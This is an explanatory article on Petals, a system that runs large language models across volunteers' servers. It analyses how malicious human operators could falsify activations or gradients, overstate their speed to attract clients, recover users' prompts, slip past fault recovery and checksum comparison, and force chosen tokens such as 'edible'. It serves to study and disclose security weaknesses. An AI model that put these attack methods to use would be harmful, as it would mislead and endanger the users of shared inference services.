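# Malicious servers in Petals: false outputs and false gradients in volunteer-run language models

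## How Petals divides a model between clients and servers

Petals is an open-source system for running large language models on computers that volunteers connect over the internet. A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the largest are too big for any computer an ordinary user owns. Petals splits the model into consecutive pieces, and each volunteer loads one. A user's program sends data from machine to machine until the data has passed through the whole model. The user gets the full model's output without owning or renting the hardware for it. However, strangers' machines do almost all of the computing, and the user's program builds its text on whatever they send back.

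Engineers and researchers from Yandex Research, HSE University, the University of Washington, Hugging Face and two other institutions developed Petals within BigScience, an open research collaboration, according to Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023). *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's design and what users can do with it. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives the full algorithms, including those that let text generation continue when a volunteer's machine drops out.

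### Why split a model at all

The developers first tested Petals with BLOOM-176B, a model that BigScience released for anyone to download. It has 176 billion parameters, or learned numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 352 GB of graphics processor (GPU) memory, while a cheap consumer GPU has 8 GB.

Offloading already made it possible to run such a model on one GPU, by keeping the parameters in ordinary memory or on disk and copying them to the GPU one layer at a time. It is slow because nearly every parameter must be copied again for each new token. Even with the parameters compressed to one byte each, copying 176 GB over a connection that carries 32 GB per second takes 5.5 seconds per token, and Borzunov and colleagues put the fastest disk-based version at 22 seconds. The other option was to pay a company that hosts the model, but such services usually don't give access to the internal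 states that researchers want to examine or change.

Petals leaves the parameters where they are and moves the much smaller intermediate results. In a model the size of OPT-175B, a Meta model about as large as BLOOM, the vector that represents one token between two layers takes up 24 KiB. The design relies on the fact that sending 24 KiB over the internet a few dozen times can be quicker than copying 176 GB inside one computer.

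In Petals, a **server** is a volunteer's machine that holds some consecutive layers of the model and runs them for other people. A **client** is the user's program. It holds the two ends of the model, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, and relies on servers to run the layers in between. One computer can be both, but users don't have to run a server. The servers and clients connected around one model form a **swarm**. Anyone with a suitable GPU can join a public swarm with two commands. A company or laboratory can also set up a private swarm, which the developers recommend for sensitive data because a server that holds the first layers can work out the user's text from the vectors it receives.

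Clients and servers need only modest hardware. For BLOOM-176B, a client needs no GPU but 12 GB of memory, most of it for 3.6 billion embedding parameters. A server needs a GPU with at least 8 GB, 16 GB of ordinary memory and a connection of 100 Mbit/s. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM would fill 44 servers with the minimum GPU memory. Petals therefore compresses the parameters to about one byte each, which reduces the number to 22 and, in the developers' tests, hardly changes the model's benchmark scores. Servers also compress the vectors they exchange, so each machine starts from a slightly rounded copy of what the previous one computed.

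### One token, step by step

Petals distributes a model in **blocks**. Each block is one Transformer layer, which consists of an attention step, a feed-forward network, normalisation and a residual connection that adds the block's input to its output. BLOOM-176B has 70 blocks. A **chain** is the sequence of servers that runs all the blocks for one client, and the vectors passed along it are **activations**, or hidden states.

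Suppose the chain has $n$ servers. Write $M_i$ for the computation of server $i$, that is, all of its blocks run one after another. The client starts with the last token of the text so far and looks up that token's embedding, a vector $h_0$, in its own memory. It sends $h_0$ to the first server, which runs its blocks and produces $h_1$. The second server turns $h_1$ into $h_2$, and so on. For every server,

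$$h_i = M_i(h_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The client receives the last vector, $h_n$, and multiplies it by its output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, either the most probable one or a random draw. That token's embedding becomes the new $h_0$, and the process repeats. In the first round, the client sends the embeddings of the whole prompt through the chain together.

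One of the 2023 tests ran BLOOM on 12 simulated servers. Nine of them held 7 blocks each, one held 3 and two held 2 each, for a total of 70, so $n = 12$ and the formula applies twelve times per token. The number of servers affects speed because the steps cannot overlap. Each server must wait for the previous one to finish, and work on the next token cannot begin until the client has chosen the current one. Generating $t$ tokens therefore takes on the order of $n \cdot t$ messages in sequence. The 12 servers generated 1.24 tokens per second with a round-trip delay under 5 milliseconds, and 0.57 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, which is plausible between continents.

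The client can see every $h_i$. In the basic version of the algorithm, each server returns its output to the client, which forwards it to the next server. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source projects, version 2.0.0 of the software, from July 2023, saved a trip by letting servers pass vectors directly to each other. In the direct arrangement that Borzunov and colleagues describe, a server sends the same output to the next server and to the client. The two recipients can compare hashes (short fingerprints of the data) to confirm that they received the same thing.

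### What servers remember, and what the client keeps

The formula leaves something out. Inside each block, the attention step combines the current token with all the earlier ones, and to do so it needs two vectors for each earlier token, known as its key and its value. Computing these afresh for every new token would waste a great deal of work. A server therefore stores them for as long as the client's session lasts, in an **attention cache**. Written in full, for the token at position $t$,

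$$h_i^{(t)} = M_i\big(h_{i-1}^{(t)};\, C_i^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $C_i^{(t-1)}$ is everything server $i$ has stored about the first $t-1$ tokens. The short form is enough wherever the cache makes no difference to the argument.

Caches are large. In a model with 96 layers and 12,288 numbers per vector, the keys and values for a single 2,048-token text take up 9.6 GB across the chain. Each server holds the only copy of its share of the cache. If a server disconnects in the middle of a sentence, that share is lost, and a replacement that holds the same blocks has no cached data for the text so far.

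Volunteers often switch their computers off without warning, so the client needs a way to replace a server during generation. For each stage of the chain, the client records all the vectors $h_{i-1}^{(1)}, h_{i-1}^{(2)}, \dots$ that went into it. When server $i$ stops responding, the client removes it from the list of usable servers and looks for others that hold the missing blocks. It then sends the recorded inputs to the replacement, which runs its blocks over all of them at once to rebuild the lost keys and values. If two servers are needed to cover the gap, the outputs of the first become the recorded inputs of the second. The client then resends the current token's vector, and generation resumes. The servers before and after the gap keep their caches and don't recompute anything.

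Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters, divided into four stages, and made each transfer between stages fail with a set probability. At one failure per hundred transfers and a text of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary method of restarting after each failure did not finish within an hour. Recomputing every earlier token at each step ran at 0.89 steps per second, and the Petals method ran at 2.17. With no failures, the ordinary method was faster, at 15.5 steps per second against 10.7 for the Petals method, which they attribute to a less mature implementation. The developers separately shut down random servers during text generation and training to check that the results were still correct.

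The same paper claims that Petals has "the same correctness guarantees as when running locally". These experiments support the claim for servers that stop responding, which was the only kind of failure they tested. The recovery procedure starts when a request fails, so a server that promptly returns the wrong vector doesn't trigger it. The guarantee therefore assumes that any server that responds has run the right blocks on the right input.

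### How servers choose blocks and clients choose servers

Petals coordinates servers through a distributed hash table, a shared directory stored by the participants themselves, rather than a central computer that hands out work. Each server periodically announces in this table which blocks it holds and how many tokens per second it can process. The server measures this speed itself by testing its internet connection and running a short benchmark on its GPU, and publishes the lower of the two results.

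A new server uses the directory to choose which blocks to hold. For each block $b$, it adds up the announced speeds of all the servers that hold $b$ to get a total $T_b$. A model can only run as fast as its slowest block, so a server with room for $K$ blocks picks the run of $K$ consecutive blocks that contains the lowest total. If several runs tie, it compares their second-lowest totals, and so on. Suppose a model has six blocks with totals of 50, 20, 30, 10, 40 and 40, and the server has room for two. Blocks 3 and 4 (30 and 10) and blocks 4 and 5 (10 and 40) both include the lowest total, 10. The server picks blocks 3 and 4 because their second-lowest total is 30 rather than 40.

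Servers repeat this calculation from time to time. If a move, together with the moves that other servers would then make, would raise the swarm's total speed by at least 20%, the server drops its blocks and loads new ones. A lower threshold led to too many moves, and each move wipes the attention caches for the affected blocks. Borzunov and colleagues simulated a day-and-night cycle with 206 servers, with 100 to 110 on at the peak and 15 to 25 at the lowest point. The swarm mostly stayed within 10 to 15% of the best possible speed. With blocks assigned at random, it had no complete chain most of the time. When few servers are on, only one may hold a given block, and every client has to use it.

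Clients read the same directory to build their chains. For text generation a client wants the chain with the shortest total time, which it estimates roughly as

$$\text{time} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i + b_i\, c_i \right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the network delay to server $i$, $b_i$ is the number of blocks it will run, and $c_i$ is its time per block. The client measures the delay by pinging the server, and takes the time per block from the server's own announcement. Finding the best chain is then a shortest-path problem, like route planning on a road map, with the first and last blocks as the two ends of the journey. The client keeps the solution up to date in the background as servers come and go.

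Early versions of the software chose servers badly and could settle on slow, distant ones. According to the release notes for version 2.0.0, the client now also considers the delays between one server and the next, and whether a server has enough free memory for the client's attention cache. Servers measure the delays to their possible successors and publish them in the directory. Much of what the client knows about a server therefore comes from that server, so an obvious first step for a dishonest operator is to publish false information.

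### Fine-tuning through the same servers

Clients can also use a swarm to train. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters for a new task, would need almost 3 TB of GPU memory for BLOOM-176B. Petals instead supports **parameter-efficient fine-tuning**, in which the original model stays fixed and the user trains a small set of added parameters, the **adapter**. The simplest kind is a soft prompt, a few trained vectors that the client puts before the embedded text. Petals is designed so that clients own the trained parameters and servers host the original ones. For each batch of examples, the client sends activations forward through a chain of servers and computes the error. It then runs the chain in reverse, and each server returns gradients, which the client uses to update its parameters. A server can falsify these gradients just as it can falsify activations. Servers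 never update their weights, so many clients can train different adapters on the same machines without interfering with one another. If a server fails, the client repeats the request, since training leaves no attention cache to rebuild. Finished adapters are small files that users can publish. Since version 2.0.0, a server can load a published LoRA adapter, a common type, and apply it when a client asks.

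### How large the tests were, and where the project stands in 2026

The most realistic published test used 14 servers in Europe and North America. They were personal machines and university computers with five different models of GPU and connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s, and four were behind firewalls. Together they ran BLOOM-176B at 0.83 tokens per second for short texts and 0.79 for texts of 2,048 tokens. Offloading on ideal hardware would reach 0.18. Llama 2, a smaller and newer model with 70 billion parameters, ran at 2.29 tokens per second on three modest data-centre GPUs connected by a fast network. Willison, an outside user, reported in *Petals*, a blog note of January 2023, that he had run BLOOM on the public swarm from a free online notebook. He downloaded 8 GB of the 352 GB model, about the expected size of the client's embeddings.

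A test with fourteen servers is enough to show that the method works over real connections, but it provides little evidence about a large open swarm, where a client knows nothing about the owners of the machines.

Development has since stopped, or very nearly. The repository record on Ecosyste.ms dates the last release, version 2.2.0, to 6 September 2023 and the last code change to 7 September 2024. The default package is still 2.2.0.post1, according to Petals' download page, *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style*. The code in the repository is somewhat newer. Its introductory page lists Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion parameters, while the packaged version supports models only up to Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, and it has instructions for volunteers to install directly from the repository. Nobody has formally closed the project, and people still find it. The repository had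 more than 10,000 stars on GitHub in May 2026. But SourcePulse's *petals*, a later snapshot of the repository, shows no new issues or proposed changes over 30 days. Any weakness in the September 2024 code is therefore presumably still there, unless the operators of a particular swarm have fixed it in their own copy.

The condition of the public swarm is harder to establish. Volunteers can keep running servers for years after code updates stop, so an inactive repository does not prove that the swarm is empty. The project has a monitoring page that lists connected servers, but there seems to be no published count for 2026 of servers or of models that still have a complete chain. Private swarms do not have to appear on any public list.

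## How a dishonest server enters a chain, and what the built-in safeguards miss

The developers of Petals warn on its introductory page that people serving model layers in the public swarm could read users' inputs and outputs "or modify them in a malicious way". Modifying them takes little skill because the server program is open source and runs on the operator's own computer. An operator can edit the line that returns the result and then join like anyone else. The client receives an array of numbers either way. An early version of the client checked that the array had the same shape as the one it had sent, but any array of the right shape passes that check.

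### Reasons to return a wrong result

In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues named two motives for running a malicious server, one of which is to influence other people's outputs. On the developers' chat website, the web server acts as the client for every visitor, so one malicious server in its chain could affect text that many people read.

The other motive is to collect a reward without doing the work. It depends on a scheme the developers had only proposed, in which operators would earn points for running layers and spend them on faster service. Without points, an operator who doesn't want to pay for the electricity can switch the machine off, so the motive is weak among unpaid volunteers. Any form of payment would strengthen it.

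How often a server has reason to cheat depends on its operator's motive. An operator who wants to save work gains by cheating on every request. The method that takes the least computation is to return the input unchanged, which amounts to skipping the server's blocks because they have residual connections. An operator who wants to influence particular users gains only by cheating on their requests, and does better to answer all the others correctly so that there are fewer wrong results to notice.

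Some wrong results are accidents. In their advice to contributors, the Petals developers ask people who change the server code not to connect their test machines to the public swarm, because a broken server may return incorrect results to other users. An operator could also serve altered weights without knowing it. According to the Petals commit notes, the developers' log of code changes, a server can load Llama from any uploader's copy, but the directory lists the server's blocks under the model's name without the uploader's name. The developers chose this because several copies with minor differences were in use. A client therefore can't tell from the name which copy a server has loaded.

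A server can also do harm by deliberately responding slowly, though users notice this more easily than altered activations. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists both as threats to systems like Petals.

### What a server can read

To falsify responses to only selected requests, an operator has to know something about what those requests contain. The weights are public, so the operator can download the whole model, not just the blocks that the server runs, and knows where those blocks sit in the model. The server receives the vectors for the whole prompt before it has to return anything. If the client wants the server to apply a published adapter, the request names the adapter.

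The first server in the chain has the easiest task because it receives token embeddings, which are rows of a public table. BLOOM's table has 250,880 rows of 14,336 numbers each. The server can identify each token by finding the row closest to the incoming vector, which takes about as much arithmetic as the client's own step of scoring the vocabulary. Compression changes the vectors slightly, but probably not enough to make a different row the closest. The server can therefore search a prompt for a name or phrase before it replies, and falsify only the requests that contain it. It can also read the generated text, because each token the client picks comes back to the first server as the next embedding.

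The last server can read the output even earlier. It can multiply its own result by the public output matrix and get the same scores the client is about to compute.

The Petals papers warn about the servers that hold the first layers. The results of Qu and colleagues suggest that the warning should cover every server. They divided Llama-65B, a model from Meta, among four participants. The attacker ran its own layers correctly, kept a copy of the vectors it had received, and afterwards searched for a text that would produce them. The search had two stages:

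1. The attacker starts from guessed embeddings, runs them through the preceding layers and adjusts them until the result matches the recorded vectors. A penalty keeps the guesses close to the embeddings of real tokens.
2. It then picks tokens from left to right. At each position it tries up to 20 candidates, ten of them close to the guessed embedding and ten that a small language model considers likely, and keeps the one whose activation fits best. This works because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

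On 150 airline reviews, the attack recovered 92.0% of the tokens from activations that had passed through 20 layers, 90.5% after 40 layers and 88.4% after 60. The best earlier method recovered 22.8% after 60 layers. At that depth, the attack fully recovered only about two thirds of names and other key terms. It still recovered 85.4% of the tokens when the participants used a fine-tuned version of the model and the attacker did not know the adapter weights in the earlier layers. Adding random noise to the activations as a defence reduced the figure to 79.5%.

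Petals is more exposed than the system in these experiments. Qu and colleagues had the client run the first layers so that its prompt would not leak directly. A Petals client runs no blocks, so a stranger's server runs the first ones.

But the attack is slow. It needs 2,000 rounds of adjustment per prompt at the standard setting, and the attacker ran it after the text was finished. A server in the middle of the chain could read old prompts this way, but it probably couldn't recover a new one in time to decide whether to falsify the reply. Recognising a prompt's topic should take much less work. An operator could run the open model on sample texts and train a small classifier on the activations at the server's position in the chain. Qu and colleagues did not test this, but their recovery rates imply that the activations contain enough information to identify the topic.

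### What draws clients to a server

A malicious server has no effect until a client includes it in a chain. Its operator can misstate most of the information the client uses to choose servers.

| What the client considers | Who supplies it | Can an operator misstate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which blocks the server holds | The server | Yes |
| How fast it computes | The server, from its own benchmark | Yes |
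| How much memory it has free for attention caches | The server | Yes |
| Delay between the client and a possible first or last server | The client, by pinging | Only in part: the server can answer pings promptly and real requests slowly |
| Delay between one server and the next | The earlier of the two servers | Yes, if the earlier server is malicious |

The standard software picks the blocks that are worst served, but operators can set the range by hand with an option included in Petals' test commands for contributors. An operator who wants to read prompts can take the first blocks. One who doesn't intend to compute anything doesn't need to load the weights into memory, and could announce all 70 blocks of BLOOM from a cheap machine. Clients would favor that server because every extra server in a chain adds network delay.

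Overstating speed also works, within a limit that depends on the task. In text generation, the client minimises the sum of delay and computing time. Suppose an honest server holds ten blocks, has a delay of 20 milliseconds and takes 5 milliseconds per block, for a total of 70. A malicious server with the same blocks has a delay of 50 milliseconds and takes 8 per block, for a total of 130. If it announces 1 millisecond per block, its total appears to be 60 and the client prefers it. If its delay were 80 milliseconds, no announcement would be enough, because the time per block can't fall below zero. Since the client measures the delay itself, it has some protection against distant servers, but very little against a machine that an operator rents nearby.

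Fine-tuning has no such limit. The client sends large batches and total capacity matters, so it picks servers at random, with probabilities proportional to their announced speeds. In the commit notes' example, three servers hold the same blocks and announce speeds of 1,000, 500 and 1. The slowest gets about one request in 1,500. If its operator announced 10,000 instead, it would get 87% of requests.

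False announcements can also drive honest servers away, because servers use the same directory to decide where they are needed. In the earlier six-block model, with announced totals of 50, 20, 30, 10, 40 and 40 tokens per second, suppose that a single honest server with room for one block provides the 10 on block 4. If a malicious server loads block 4 and announces a speed of 1,000, block 2 appears to be the bottleneck, at 20. At its next check, the honest server calculates that moving to block 2 would raise the lowest total from 20 to 30, a gain of 50%. The published rule requires only 20%, so the honest server moves, and every client then has to use the malicious one for block 4. The developers' simulations of this rule did not include servers that misstate their speed, so it is unclear how easily the trick would work in a large swarm, where most blocks are held by several servers.

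### The chance of meeting a malicious server

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of all servers is malicious and that a client picks the $n$ servers of its chain at random. Each pick is honest with probability $1-f$, so if the picks are independent, all of them are honest with probability $(1-f)^n$. The probability that the chain contains at least one malicious server is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

| Servers in the chain | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 5% | $f$ = 10% |
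|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 14 | 13% | 51% | 77% |
| 22 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 44 | 36% | 90% | 99% |

All chain lengths are for BLOOM. The developers ran it on three servers with large data-centre GPUs, and on fourteen servers in the real-world test. The other two rows assume the smallest permitted GPUs, with compressed weights (22 servers) and without (44 servers). The values of $f$ are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the share of malicious servers in a Petals swarm.

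The chance of including a malicious server grows quickly with the length of the chain, so a swarm of small home computers, which Petals was designed to make useful, is more exposed than a few large servers with the same share of malicious operators. Borzunov and colleagues pointed out that compressing the weights lowers the chance of a failure because fewer servers take part. For the same reason, compression lowers the chance of including a malicious server, from 90% to 68% at $f$ = 5%. Replacement servers and new sessions add further picks. A user who runs ten sessions with three freshly picked servers each makes 30 picks and, at the same $f$, has a 79% chance of meeting at least one malicious server. Prompts are easiest to read at the first position in a chain, and the chance that a malicious server holds that position is $f$, whatever the chain's length.

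Real chains are not random, however. A more general version of the formula lets the probability differ from stage to stage:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the client picks a malicious server for stage $i$. Random choice makes every $p_i$ equal to $f$. In text generation the client looks for the fastest chain, so for a client in a given place each $p_i$ tends to be close to either 0 or 1 for as long as the same servers stay online. One user may never meet the malicious server while another meets it in every session. If a malicious server is the only holder of some block, that block's $p_i$ is 1 and the exposure is 100%, even if all the other servers in the swarm are honest.

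In fine-tuning, the announced speeds enter directly. Suppose that 5% of the servers at each stage are malicious, that all servers are equally fast, and that the malicious ones announce ten times their real speed. Their share of the requests at each stage is then

$$p_i=\frac{0.05\times 10}{0.05\times 10+0.95}\approx 34\%,$$

and a chain of three contains at least one of them with a probability of 72%, compared with 14% under random choice.

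An attacker can manipulate the value of $f$. Borzunov and colleagues assume that many independent parties run the servers, but in a Sybil attack, one person starts many servers under different names. The cost of GPUs limits how many honest servers one person can run, but servers that return made-up numbers need hardly any hardware, so that limit does not apply to them.

### What fault recovery misses

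The recovery procedure starts only when a request fails, so wrong numbers don't trigger it. In the algorithm that Borzunov and colleagues published in 2023, the client never compares a server's output with anything. An honest volunteer whose connection fails is temporarily banned, for longer after repeated failures, but a server that returns wrong numbers on time is not.

Recovery from a disconnection can also preserve false outputs. Suppose the fourth server in a chain returned false vectors for the first 100 tokens. The client has recorded those vectors as the inputs of the fifth server. If the fifth server disconnects, the client sends the false vectors to its replacement, which builds a new attention cache from them.

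Now suppose the fourth server disconnects instead. Its replacement receives the third server's correct outputs and computes correctly from then on. But the fifth and all later servers still hold keys and values derived from the 100 false vectors, and the recovery procedure doesn't change their caches. Later tokens keep using these entries until the session ends, even though every server in the chain is now honest.

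The released software may handle even honest server failures less reliably than the published algorithm. In *Petals doesn't deal with server failure properly*, oldcpple (2024), a user who tested the fault tolerance, reported that the code mishandles failures and pointed to the part that stores a session's past inputs. If the report is right, recovery is less dependable in practice than the 2023 experiments suggest.

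### What the checksum comparison establishes

The 2023 paper proposes one comparison of the activations themselves. When servers pass vectors directly to each other, the client and the next server can compare hashes of what they received. Without this, a malicious server could send the correct vector to the client and a false one to the next server. The client's record would then look correct while the rest of the chain worked from false data.

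Suppose the client receives the vector $x$ from server $i$, and the next server receives $y$. Matching checksums show that $x = y$. The result is correct only if $x$ also equals $M_i(h_{i-1})$, the output of the server's blocks on the input it was given. Comparing checksums does not test this, because it does not run those blocks. A malicious server can pass by sending the same false vector to both recipients, which is also the simplest way to cheat.

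Comparing checksums still helps the client attribute errors later, because matching checksums show both which vector each server received and which one it returned. This holds only if the next server reports its checksum honestly. An accomplice could receive a false vector, compute with it, and report the checksum of the correct one. The accomplice's output would then not follow from the input the client has on record, so a later replay would point to the accomplice instead of the server that sent the false vector.

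The comparison also runs in the background, so generation doesn't have to wait for it. By the time a mismatch appears, the client may already have chosen the next token and shown it to the user.

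## How false activations change the generated text

A client that accepts a false vector still computes the scores and picks the next token itself. The resulting text may be unchanged, slightly worse, gibberish, or a sentence the server's operator chose. An operator who cheats to save work has little control over which of these happens. Choosing the result takes extra work, and the amount depends mainly on the server's place in the chain.

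### Cheating to save work

*VeriLLM* (2025), a proposed system for checking language models that strangers run, lists the shortcuts a dishonest operator might take. The operator might run a smaller model or a more heavily quantised one, whose parameters are rounded to take up fewer bits. They might also stop the computation early, or return vectors that they saved from earlier work or made up.

A Petals server can skip some or all of its assigned blocks more easily than it can substitute a smaller model. A server for BLOOM has to return 14,336 numbers per token, and smaller models usually work with shorter vectors.

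Write $\Delta_i(h_{i-1})$ for everything that the blocks of server $i$ add to their input. Because of the residual connections,

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + \Delta_i(h_{i-1}).$$

A server that skips its blocks returns $h_{i-1}$. This vector lacks $\Delta_i$, but it is otherwise an ordinary activation that the next server can process. Call the difference between the returned vector and the correct one the error, $e_i$. If the next server is honest, the error in its output is

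$$e_{i+1} = e_i + \big[\Delta_{i+1}(h_i+e_i) - \Delta_{i+1}(h_i)\big].$$

The residual connection passes on the first term unchanged. The part in brackets is new error, added because the next server's blocks worked from the wrong input. It can increase the total error or happen to cancel some of it. The later blocks can't calculate the error and subtract it, because they have no copy of the correct vector.

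A toy example with single numbers instead of vectors shows both parts of the error. Suppose each of three servers adds 20% to its input and the client sends 10. The honest results are 12, 14.4 and 17.28. If the second server returns its input unchanged, the results are 12, 12 and 14.4. The second result is too low by 2.4 and the third by 2.88. The error grows by 0.48 because the third server honestly adds 20% to an input that is already 2.4 too low.

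A server that skips its work removes the blocks it holds from the model. Most servers in the developers' twelve-server test held 7 of BLOOM's 70 blocks, so one that skipped its work would remove a tenth of the model. In a chain of three servers, it would remove about a third. Language models can often lose a few middle layers and still write readable text, because each layer changes the vectors only a little. The first layers are harder to do without, because they turn token embeddings into the kind of vectors that the later layers were trained to process. A user might therefore notice only that the answers are less accurate than they expected from the model's reputation, or might get nonsense from the first word.

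Rounding the weights more coarsely than a server should is a milder form of cheating. The resulting errors point in no particular direction, and models tolerate such errors well when they are small. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) made random changes of less than 1% of the vectors' length in three open models, and scores on tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions stayed within five percentage points of normal. Slightly coarser rounding is therefore unlikely to do visible harm, though the harm will increase as the server uses fewer bits.

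Old or invented vectors do more damage. If the last server in a chain keeps returning the same vector, the client computes the same scores for each token, and if it always takes the most probable token, it writes the same word over and over. If the server returns a vector from another user's session, the client picks a token that fits that user's text. If the server returns random numbers, the client picks more or less random tokens. An operator who wants to keep collecting a reward would avoid such obvious nonsense, so skipped blocks and coarse rounding are more likely forms of careless cheating.

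### From a wrong vector to a different text

A small error in the last vector often changes nothing. Let $w_v$ be the row of the client's output matrix that belongs to token $v$. The token's score is $w_v \cdot h_n$, so an error $e_n$ changes the gap between the scores of two tokens $a$ and $b$ by

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot e_n.$$

A client that always picks the highest-scoring token will pick a different one only if this change is larger than the leading token's advantage. In the middle of a common phrase, one token may lead by so much that a moderate error has no effect, but when two words fit almost equally well, a tiny error can change which one the client picks.

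A longer text contains more of these close decisions, so an error is more likely to change at least one of them. Suppose an error changes the choice at one token in 200 on average. The chance that at least one of the next 200 tokens differs is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%, and over 500 tokens it is about 92%. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can diverge completely, because every later choice depends on the tokens before it.

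False activations can change the text without making it worse. If the choice was between "large" and "big", the rest of the reply may be just as accurate. This makes careless cheating hard to recognize from the text alone. A client that samples tokens at random also gets different replies to the same prompt from honest servers, and a mistake in a reply may be the model's own.

### How one false vector affects later tokens

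A server that falsifies one vector and then behaves honestly can still affect the rest of the session. The false vector can change which token the client adds to the text, and every server then processes that token as part of the user's text. It can also change what later servers store in their attention caches.

In each block, the attention step computes a weighted average over the tokens so far. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the result for the token at position $t$ is

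$$a^{(t)}=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v^{(s)}, \qquad \alpha_{t,s}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q^{(t)}\cdot k^{(s)}\big)}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}\exp\!\big(q^{(t)}\cdot k^{(r)}\big)}.$$

Here $v^{(s)}$ and $k^{(s)}$ are the value and key of the token at position $s$, and the query $q^{(t)}$ is a vector the block computes from the current token. The weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ add up to 1. A block computes the key and value at position $s$ from the activation it received there. If that activation was false, both are wrong, and the block reuses them for every later token.

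The false value affects what the later token takes from position $s$, and the false key affects how much it takes. If the entry at position $s$ would normally have a weight of 1%, a false key that raises $q^{(t)}\cdot k^{(s)}$ by 3 increases that weight to about 17%. A false key can also lower the weight to almost nothing. One false vector may therefore strongly affect some later tokens and hardly affect others.

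Falsifying the activations for the prompt affects the generated text more than falsifying those for a single later token. If a server returns false vectors for a 100-token prompt, every later block stores 100 false keys and 100 false values before the client picks the first new token. Shi and colleagues point out that the activations servers exchange while processing the prompt influence every token the model then generates.

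The number of affected caches depends on the server's position. The next table shows the case where ten servers each hold seven of BLOOM's 70 blocks.

| Malicious server | Later blocks that store false keys and values | Honest blocks between its output and the next token |
|---|---|---|
| First (blocks 1 to 7) | 63 | 63 |
| Fifth (blocks 29 to 35) | 35 | 35 |
| Last (blocks 64 to 70) | None | None |

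A server at the start of the chain can do lasting damage with a single false response because later servers store data derived from it, but its false vectors pass through many honest blocks before they affect a token. The last server sends its output straight to the client, so its false vectors directly affect the next token. No later server stores anything derived from them, so once the last server returns correct vectors again, the earlier false ones affect the text only through the tokens already chosen.

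### What replacing the server repairs

If an honest server replaces the malicious one, the later servers keep their false cache entries, as in the earlier example of the fourth server. The false tokens also stay in the text, because the client in Borzunov and colleagues' published pseudocode never shortens the text it has generated.

A full repair is possible in principle. Suppose that server 4 returned its first false vector for the token at position 101. The tokens up to and including position 101 are sound, because the client had already picked the 101st when the false vector arrived. Everything from token 102 onwards is suspect. The client would have to:

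1. remove the tokens after position 101 from the text,
2. replace server 4,
3. discard the entries from position 101 onwards in the caches of all later servers, and
4. run position 101 through the new server and the later ones again, then continue writing.

The earlier entries in those caches can stay, so a client that quickly detects the problem loses little work, provided it can identify which server returned the false vector and at which token. Otherwise, the safest course is to start again from the original prompt on a different chain. The client then has to exclude the old servers, because it looks for the fastest chain and would probably choose most of them again.

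A false passage can still affect later text after the client starts a new session with the whole text so far, because the new servers build correct caches for a text that includes the passage. This can easily happen in a chat program, where the client typically sends the whole conversation again with each new question. If a malicious server made the model give the wrong dose of a medicine in the first answer, a later answer may rely on that dose even if all the servers that produced the later answer were honest.

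Some clients use beam search, which keeps several possible continuations of a text and drops the less likely ones as it goes. According to Borzunov and colleagues, such a client clones the attention cache for each continuation. If the cache contains false entries for the prompt, every copy contains them too, so comparing the continuations doesn't reveal the error.

### How the last server can choose a token

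A malicious server makes a targeted change when it returns a false vector to get a particular output. The last server can do this most easily because its operator can calculate in advance the scores that any vector would produce.

Suppose a user asks about a mushroom, the reply so far is "This mushroom is", and only three words are plausible. The client converts each score $z_v$ into a probability with the formula

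$$p_v=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. With the honest vector and $T=1$, the result might be the second and third columns of this table. The last two columns assume a false vector that raises the score of "edible" from 2 to 7 and leaves the others as they were.

| Next word | Honest score | Honest probability | False score | False probability |
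|---|---|---|---|---|
| poisonous | 3 | 67% | 3 | 2% |
| edible | 2 | 24% | 7 | 98% |
| rare | 1 | 9% | 1 | under 1% |

The client still draws the word at random on its own computer, but 98 draws out of 100 now give "edible". Local sampling protects the user only if the scores are correct. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the false word's probability to 84%, but it also makes the rest of the text more random. A client that always takes the most probable word gets "edible" every time.

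The client can restrict which tokens it accepts, which prevents some kinds of manipulation. If it accepts only "yes" or "no", a server can't make it print a web address. But the last server can still choose between yes and no, so it controls the whole output when someone uses the model to sort documents or answer yes-or-no questions.

The last server can't set every token's score independently, because BLOOM's vocabulary has far more tokens than the vector it returns has numbers. A vector that favours one token also shifts the scores of others. Clients also normalise this vector before they compute the scores, which removes most of the effect of its overall size, so the server can't make a score arbitrarily high by returning enormous numbers. Within these limits, the server can still easily favour one plausible token over another.

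A malicious server doesn't need to send false vectors often. If one false vector makes the model write "This mushroom is edible", the model will tend to continue as though the statement were true, perhaps with advice on cooking. The meaning of the whole reply has changed, even though every later vector can be correct for the text so far. To control the wording throughout, the server's operator has to intervene again wherever the model would write something else.

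### Why earlier servers also have influence

An earlier server can't set the scores directly, because honest blocks process its vectors before they reach the client. But the later servers receive the user's text only as activations. If the first server returned activations for a different prompt of the same length, the later servers would correctly compute a reply to that other prompt. The reply itself would be the client's only sign that its prompt had been replaced.

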